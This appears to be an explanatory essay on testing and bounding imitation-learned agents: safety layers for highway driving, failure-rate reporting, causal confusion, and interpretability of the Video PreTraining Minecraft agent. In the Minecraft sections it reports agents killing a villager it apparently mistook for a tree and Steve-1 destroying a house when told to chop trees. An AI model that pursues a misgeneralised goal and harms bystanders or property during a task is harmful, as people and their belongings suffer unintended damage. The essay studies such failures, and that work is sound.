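Developers can add a safety layer, a program that checks each action before the agent takes it, instead of trying to find every failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) compares its own method with a simple version of this. The simple version checks a reward-trained agent's possible actions from highest-valued to lowest and carries out the first that meets a safety condition.

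The same approach could work for an imitator, with actions ordered by probability. If the policy gives 70% to driving on, 29.5% to braking gently and 0.5% to braking hard, and only hard braking is safe, the car brakes hard.

Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, built a safety layer for agents that imitate motorway drivers. It treats an action as safe if the car could still avoid a collision afterwards by braking or swerving, whatever the other cars did within set limits on speed and acceleration. It works in four steps:

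1. The policy proposes an acceleration and a sideways movement.
2. The program divides the possible actions into a grid and works out which cells contain only safe actions.
3. If the proposed action is in an unsafe cell, the program replaces it with one from the nearest safe cell.
4. If no cell is safe, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre that the program checked at the previous step.

A car that starts with a safe action therefore always has another one available, as long as the assumptions hold.

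Suppose two cars are travelling 40 metres apart at 30 metres per second, and the rear car can slow down by 6 metres per second every second. It needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. If the program assumes that the front car can slow by at most 8 metres per second every second, that car will travel at least 56 metres before stopping. The rear car then has 96 metres available, so the program classifies the situation as safe. But if the front car hits a fallen tree and stops instantly, the rear car has only 40 metres and will crash. The program worked as intended, but its designers' assumption about the front car was wrong.

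Geiger and Straehle tested the layer on recorded motorway traffic. Imitators without it crashed or left the road in 11% to 22% of runs, and those with it in 0%, rounded to the nearest percent. But the tests suited the layer's assumptions. The researchers removed starts that were already unsafe and any vehicle once it was behind the agent, and the remaining vehicles followed their recorded paths. The whole dataset had only about 1,500 recordings, so even if all had been test runs and none had ended in a crash, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.2% for the crash rate. The case for a much lower rate therefore depends on the proof and its assumptions.

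The layer also made the agents less like the recorded drivers. After four seconds, they were about 1.7 metres from the human driver's recorded position, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 metres for agents without the layer. Geiger and Straehle note that worst-case reasoning can make a car too cautious, while people often balance safety and progress surprisingly well.

Safety layers also depend on accurate information about the surroundings. The Video PreTraining agent hit a villager that it mistook for a tree. A layer that forbids hitting villagers would have prevented this if it read the villager's position directly from the game, but it might have made the same mistake if it had to recognise the villager from the screen image the agent used.

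### What a test report should contain

A claim that an agent is bounded should come with enough detail for a reader to check it. Here is what a report might contain for an invented Minecraft agent:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent tested | one saved version, with any later reward training and any safety layer listed |
| Situations sampled | 3 million ten-minute episodes, with maps and other players drawn at random from a server's records |
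| Failure, defined before testing | the agent burns or breaks ten or more blocks of another player's building |
| Result | no failures, so at most 1 per million episodes |
| Targeted search | method, number of runs and share of planted faults found |
| Human rate | 2 failures in 1 million recorded episodes, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 7.2 per million |

If testers define failure only after seeing the results, they can excuse any bad outcome, such as a fire, as an accident. They also have to use the same definition for people and agents, which is difficult on real roads. Kusano and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* that developers of self-driving cars report crashes under a different standard from the one police use to record human crashes. The situations should match too, which is why Waymo compares its cars with people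 driving on surface streets.

The table has too little human data to show that the agent is safer than people, even though the agent's upper limit is 1 failure per million episodes and the measured human rate is 2. The true human rate could be as low as 0.24 per million, and showing that the agent was below that would take more than 12 million episodes without a failure. More human data could settle the question sooner. If 10 million human episodes contained 20 failures, the interval for the human rate would be about 1.2 to 3.1 per million, and the agent's current limit would be below it.

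## Does an agent that acts like a human decide like one?

A measured failure rate covers only the kinds of situation sampled. For other situations, people often predict what an agent will do from what a person would want. If a simulated car slows down outside schools, they assume it is slowing for the children and expect it to slow down for children elsewhere. Such predictions are reliable only if the agent responds to the same things people do.

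### Two policies that fit the same recordings

Suppose a developer has recordings of 1,000 drives past a school. In half of them, children stand by the road, a warden holds up a sign, and the drivers slow down. In the other half, there are no children and no warden. One policy learns to slow down for children and another for signs.

| Situation | Recordings | Policy that responds to children | Policy that responds to signs |
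|---|---|---|---|
| Children and sign | 500 | slows down | slows down |
| Neither | 500 | drives on | drives on |
| Children, no sign | 0 | slows down | drives on |
| Sign, no children | 0 | drives on | slows down |

Suppose one driving policy slows down for children and another slows down for the crossing warden, but children and wardens always appear together in the recordings. Both policies predict every recorded action, so the behaviour-cloning objective gives them the same score. Judges and classifiers couldn't tell them apart by when they slow down if every test scene resembled the recordings. Another thousand similar recordings wouldn't help, but a single drive past children with no warden would reveal the difference. To find out what a policy responds to, testers have to change one feature and keep the rest the same.

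In this example the two features coincide because of how the school is run. An agent's own actions can also make two features coincide in a misleading way. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, although it is braking that turns on the light.

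Suppose a driving recording has 1,000 moments and includes ten stops for pedestrians, each lasting 20 moments. The brake light turns on and off one moment after the driver presses and releases the brake. A policy that brakes only when the light is on is wrong at the first moment of each stop and at the first moment after it. That is 20 errors, so the policy predicts 98% of the recorded actions correctly. When the policy itself drives, however, the light is off at the start, so the policy never brakes, the light never comes on, and the car hits all ten pedestrians.

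De Haan and colleagues tested this in simple control tasks and Atari games, using computer-generated demonstrations rather than human play. They trained two identical networks on the same demonstrations but also gave one the previous action, shown in the Atari games as a small number on the screen. Both predicted held-back actions almost perfectly. When the networks performed the tasks themselves, the one with the extra information needed far more demonstrations to do as well as the other, or never caught up. In Pong, it played worse than the other network even though it predicted the demonstrator's actions more accurately.

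They also cite an earlier driving test in the game Grand Theft Auto V, where an imitator that received the car's past positions predicted recordings better than one that didn't, but drove only about half as far. It also had more collisions (6.5 on average, compared with 3.4), though the collision counts varied so much that the difference in distance is better evidence. The standard *Game-TARS* model, which was trained on human play, had the same problem, as it had largely learned to repeat its last action.

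Their remedy is to train one network with an on/off switch for each input feature. With n features, the network can act as 2ⁿ policies, or 1,024 for ten features. They then look for the best switch settings, either by asking the expert what to do in situations where the policies' actions differ most, or by running the policies and comparing their rewards. Both methods add information that isn't in the recordings.

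More recent work still looks for remedies. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard as a hidden common cause, which makes the driver brake and so turns on the light. *GABRIL* (2025) uses data on where people look, which could show that a driver was watching the pedestrian instead of the dashboard. However, people also look at things that don't affect what they do.

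### What the Minecraft agent remembers

Few studies have looked inside an imitation-pretrained game agent to see what it responds to. The most detailed, by Jucys and colleagues, examined the Video PreTraining agent. They used a version that its developers had trained further with rewards for making a diamond pickaxe, so their findings may not apply to the version trained only by imitation.

The agent's network receives the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play. Making a diamond pickaxe takes the agent between three and ten minutes, so it can't rely on remembering the earlier stages. To see how the agent keeps track of the task, the researchers looked at the network's attention weights, which determine how much each past frame contributes to the current calculation. The network has 64 attention heads, each with its own weights.

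Some attention heads always gave high weight to the last three or four frames. Others kept giving high weight to particular earlier frames, such as the one where a stone block broke or the one with the message that the agent had made a stone pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues suggest that the recent frames show what the agent is doing now and the older ones help it recognise which stage it has reached. They call this speculative, because a high attention weight doesn't show that a frame changed the agent's action.

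Removing the agent's memory gives more direct evidence. When the researchers let the agent see only the current frame, it barely reached a tree, chopped a single log and never crafted anything. When the agent had its memory, frames from before the 6.4-second window could still change the probabilities of its actions, but only by about 0.1%.

Jucys and colleagues conclude that the agent has probably learned to play differently from people. This seems right for memory. If a monster walks behind a wall and stays there for ten seconds, a person will still be wary of it, but this agent will retain almost no information about it, however human its movements look.

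### Why did it attack the villager?

The researchers suspected that the agent recognised trees by superficial features, so they looked for villagers standing under leaves. In ordinary villages the agent sometimes attacked one, but the villager quickly ran away and the agent stopped. They then built a scene in which a villager in brown clothes took the place of a tree trunk, with leaves and logs overhead and four invisible blocks to keep him still. In roughly 30% of episodes the agent killed him, which takes about 20 punches.

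Several observations support the idea that the agent mistook the villager for a tree. In one recording, it punched him for about three seconds, then looked up to chop the logs above. In another, it opened its inventory after the attack, as it normally does after attacking a tree. A picture of what one of its image-processing layers detected showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree.

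The researchers also changed the network's internal signals. They recorded these signals when the agent faced a tree and when it stood in an empty field, then added three times the difference while it played. The agent kept punching even when nothing was in front of it. When they subtracted the difference instead, it ignored a tree directly in front of it. Something in that difference therefore affects whether the agent attacks, but the two scenes differ in more than the presence of a tree. Adding the difference also left the agent unable to achieve goals it had achieved before.

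One result suggests that the agent did not fully confuse the villager with a tree. Its probability of attacking is often above 99.99% when a tree is right in front of it. When the researchers blocked any attack with a probability below 99%, the agent left the villager alone and still chopped a tree, so it was apparently less certain about the villager. The rule also left the agent stuck when it tried to dig through grass. The researchers describe this test as preliminary.

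The experiment doesn't show which feature caused the attacks. The villager wore brown, stood still, had leaves above him and couldn't escape. Jucys and colleagues report no comparison with a villager in other clothes or one held still in the open. If different clothes reduced the killing rate from 30% to 10%, testers would need about 62 episodes with each outfit to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing all eight combinations of clothes, leaves and standing still would take about 500 episodes. At 15 minutes each, they would need about 124 hours of processor time, which is feasible.

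Testing an agent in only a few episodes can be misleading. On their first attempt, the researchers gave the agent enough logs for a crafting table, and it threw them away and went looking for trees. They needed more than 500 further episodes to see this again, and in most of those episodes the agent used the logs sensibly.

It's also unclear how far the villager result applies to other agents. Jucys and colleagues studied one saved version of one agent, which they compare to a biology laboratory with a single rat, and they expect that retrained copies might treat the villager differently. They did find that Steve-1, which is built on Video PreTraining and follows written instructions, spent several minutes destroying a house when told to chop trees. But Steve-1 shares much of its training with the first agent, so its behavior is weak evidence about agents in general. Rewards for collecting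 logs could also have strengthened the habit of hitting anything that looks like a trunk, and only a test of the version trained purely by imitation would show whether they did.

The researchers call the attack goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation. But the agent may have had its usual goal of collecting wood and failed to recognise the villager in front of it. A clearer view of his face might stop the attack if the agent had misrecognised him, but wouldn't help if it had learned to hit brown upright things in general.

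### Human biases in chess

Chess players have well-documented blind spots, so researchers can check whether an imitator shares them. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) did this with Maia, the behaviour-cloned chess program that matches about half of human moves. They had paired Maia with Leela, which learned by self-play, and had the two take turns at random against Stockfish. This produced unfamiliar positions, and they wanted to know whether Maia still played like a person in them.

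They collected 10,000 pairs of moves from positions where Maia and Leela disagreed, and looked for biases described in a book on moves that people tend to overlook:

| Human tendency | Maia compared with Leela |
|---|---|
| Prefers aggressive moves | more captures and checks |
| Follows rules taught in chess clubs | castles more, moves knights, bishops and queens more |
| Overlooks moves on the sides of the board | fewer such moves |
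| Overlooks backward moves | no aversion found |

This is decent evidence that Maia's style remains more human than Leela's in unusual positions. It doesn't show that the biases are as strong in Maia as in people, because the comparison included no human players. Even if Maia captures more often than Leela, it might capture much more or much less often than a person would.

The finding that Maia shows no aversion to backward moves is also hard to interpret, because the human bias is to overlook good retreats, while the test counted all retreats. If Leela found 80 of 100 good retreats and made no others, while Maia found only 50 but made 30 needless ones, both would play 80 backward moves. The count would show no aversion even though Maia missed 30 more good retreats than Leela. A better test would use positions in which a retreat is the best move and compare how often Maia and people of the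 same rating find it.

Even a perfect match in behaviour would not show that Maia and people choose moves for the same reasons. People may capture too often because captures catch their attention, whereas Maia may do so because captures are common in its training data. The two are also known to choose moves differently. Rautureau (2026), in *Human-Like Game-Playing Agents Beyond Behavioural Alignment*, a master's thesis at the University of Louvain, summarises research finding that chess players typically consider only three or four of more than 30 legal moves and calculate five or six moves ahead. Maia evaluates the position once and doesn't look ahead. At best, it resembles the intuition players use to pick those few candidates.

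### A chess model built from textbook ideas

Another approach is to build the model from concepts that players use. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) takes ideas about openings from a chess textbook and turns each into a small program that follows the game. Five programs count how often each type of piece has moved, and eleven track strategies such as controlling the centre, castling early and pinning an enemy piece.

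For every possible move, the researchers recorded the state of these programs before and after the move, and trained a simple model to predict whether the player chose that move. The model never receives the full board. Its inputs, unlike Maia's, have names a player would recognise, so a researcher can check whether a prediction depended on castling or on control of the centre.

Skidanov and colleagues report that their model predicts moves better than Maia, by 25% according to the paper's title. They argue that it captures how people decide. The result is encouraging, but it covers only openings, where players often follow principles they have been taught. The researchers also chose games with 10 to 20 minutes per player so that people had time to apply those principles. Even if a concept predicts a move well, it may not be why the player made it. For example, a player who castles on move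 six might be protecting the king or might have memorised the first eight moves.

The model does make that difference easier to test. Researchers could set up positions in which castling early gives up the centre, ask players to explain their choices, and check whether the model assigns the two ideas the same priorities as the players do. With Maia, they would first have to find out whether the network represents those ideas at all.

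### Do road-user models react as people do?

Researchers have measured some of the ways people in traffic respond to each other well enough to look for the same responses in a model. *Beyond RMSE* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested three models on recordings from two American highways. Each model received three seconds of a car's movement and predicted the next five.

The first effect concerns which car goes first when one joins the highway. The researchers calculated the joining car's lead as

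T = d_h/v_h − d_m/v_m,

where d is the distance to the merging point, v is speed, h is the car on the highway and m is the car joining it. If the joining car is 60 metres away at 20 metres per second and the other is 100 metres away at 25, the lead is 4 − 3 = 1 second. In the recordings, the car with a clear lead went first, and all three models reproduced this almost perfectly.

One of those models reproduced the pattern even though it predicts each car without considering the others, so a model can match a statistic about interaction without modelling interaction. That model reproduced it because a car that is clearly ahead will usually arrive first whether or not anyone reacts.

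The second effect is that highway drivers sometimes change lanes to make room for a car about to join. On one highway, they did this significantly more often when the two cars were due to arrive within a second of each other, but none of the models showed a significant difference. The model with the smallest average error in position predicted the fewest lane changes, so average error is a poor guide to whether a model has learned this kind of behaviour.

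The evidence that the models lack courtesy has two weaknesses, however. The human effect was significant in only one of ten comparisons (five time windows on each of two highways), with a p-value of 0.037, and could be due to chance. Srinivasan and colleagues also used only each model's most likely prediction. Suppose drivers change lanes 10% of the time without a conflict and 30% of the time with one, and it is impossible to tell from the recordings which drivers will do so. The most likely prediction is then always to stay in lane, so even a model with exactly the right probabilities would appear to lack courtesy. Drawing predictions at random from each model's probabilities would be a fairer test.

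*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reports a closer match for pedestrians. It presents a policy for simulated pedestrians and tests it in controlled scenes, with 100 trials per condition. Like people, the simulated pedestrians were more likely to cross when an approaching car needed longer to reach them. At similar arrival times, both were also more likely to cross in front of a faster car.

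The second tendency is informative because good sense alone doesn't explain it. A car that will arrive in four seconds is 33 metres away at 30 kilometres per hour and 56 metres away at 50. Someone who judges partly by distance will feel safer crossing in front of the faster car, although it leaves no more time and would do more harm in a collision. A policy that judged only by arrival time wouldn't show this tendency, so an agent that shows it isn't following that rule. Other non-human rules could still produce the same result.

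Some failures are obvious without statistics. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) shows a scene generated by SMART, the imitation model with high realism scores in the Waymo challenge. When the lights change at a large junction, cars turning left fail to give way to oncoming traffic, and several collide. One scene isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but someone who knew why drivers give way would not have predicted it. Rahmani and colleagues say that popular traffic simulators still rely on simple rules partly because learned models are hard to interpret and predict.

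### Does the process matter if the behaviour matches?

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behaviour alone can't settle whether a system is intelligent, because whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it. He imagined a machine whose programmers have written down every sensible conversation of a limited length. At each turn, the machine looks up a conversation that begins with what has been said so far and produces the next line. It could pass a Turing test, but Block thought it obvious that the machine itself had no intelligence.

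A game-playing version of Block's machine would store a sensible action for every possible sequence of screen images. Nobody could build it, because the number of sequences is too large. One minute of Minecraft, at 20 steps per second, has 1,200 steps, and even if only two images could follow each step, there would be 2¹²⁰⁰, or about 10³⁶¹, sequences. Block's argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) makes the more modest point that a system may reach human-like judgments through internal representations that are not human at all.

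Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it causes, including its effects on other mental states. They can agree with Block that the lookup machine doesn't think, because it has no states that play these roles. But they deny that the process has to resemble a brain physically. If darkness triggers an internal state in an agent, and that state leads the agent to build a shelter but disappears once the agent learns there are no monsters, a functionalist could say that the agent expects monsters while it is in that state.

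A difference in process affects safety only if it leads to different actions in some situation the agent might meet. Block's machine would therefore be harmless for someone who only wants to forecast an agent's actions, because its list contains a sensible action for every situation, however rare. Real agents are a concern because they can't contain such a list. The Video PreTraining network has 250 million parameters, so it has to rely on features that many situations share, and some of those may be the wrong ones.

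How an agent decides matters for its own sake when researchers use it to study how people think. *Reason to Play* (Csaba, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares AI reasoning models with people learning new games, using brain activity as well as behaviour. A match with brain activity would provide a kind of evidence that counting actions can't, but it could also arise because the person and the model are processing the same game.

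Rautureau objects to defining human-like play by behaviour alone. The thesis calls that definition functionalist, but philosophers would usually call it behaviourist. An imitator can show which move people choose without showing how or why they choose it. This matters for teaching, since advice is useful only if a player with limited memory can follow it. People also have aims other than winning. They cheat, lose deliberately, or go easy on a weaker opponent, and a record of moves doesn't show why.

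Another objection is that matching the average player can produce a style that nobody has. If ten players attack about 90% of the time and ten others about 10%, an agent that attacks half the time matches the average but plays like none of the twenty. Rautureau proposes a test that compares the agent's distance from the individual players nearest to it with those players' distances from their own nearest neighbours. The agent counts as an outlier if its distance is much larger. This test would flag the averaged agent, but it still measures only behaviour.

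Rautureau therefore adds a second standard, cognitive plausibility, which is how closely a program's method could resemble what a brain does. A program that examines a dozen positions before moving is more plausible than one that examines millions. Rautureau treats this standard as a matter of degree and admits that judging it is subjective. There is no conclusive evidence that plausible programs behave more like people, or that a program must be plausible to behave like a person.

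A program's limits must resemble a person's for it to be plausibly human-like. The Video PreTraining agent's 6.4-second memory is far shorter than a player's. Its effects also differ, because a player who forgets where the iron was usually still remembers looking for it.
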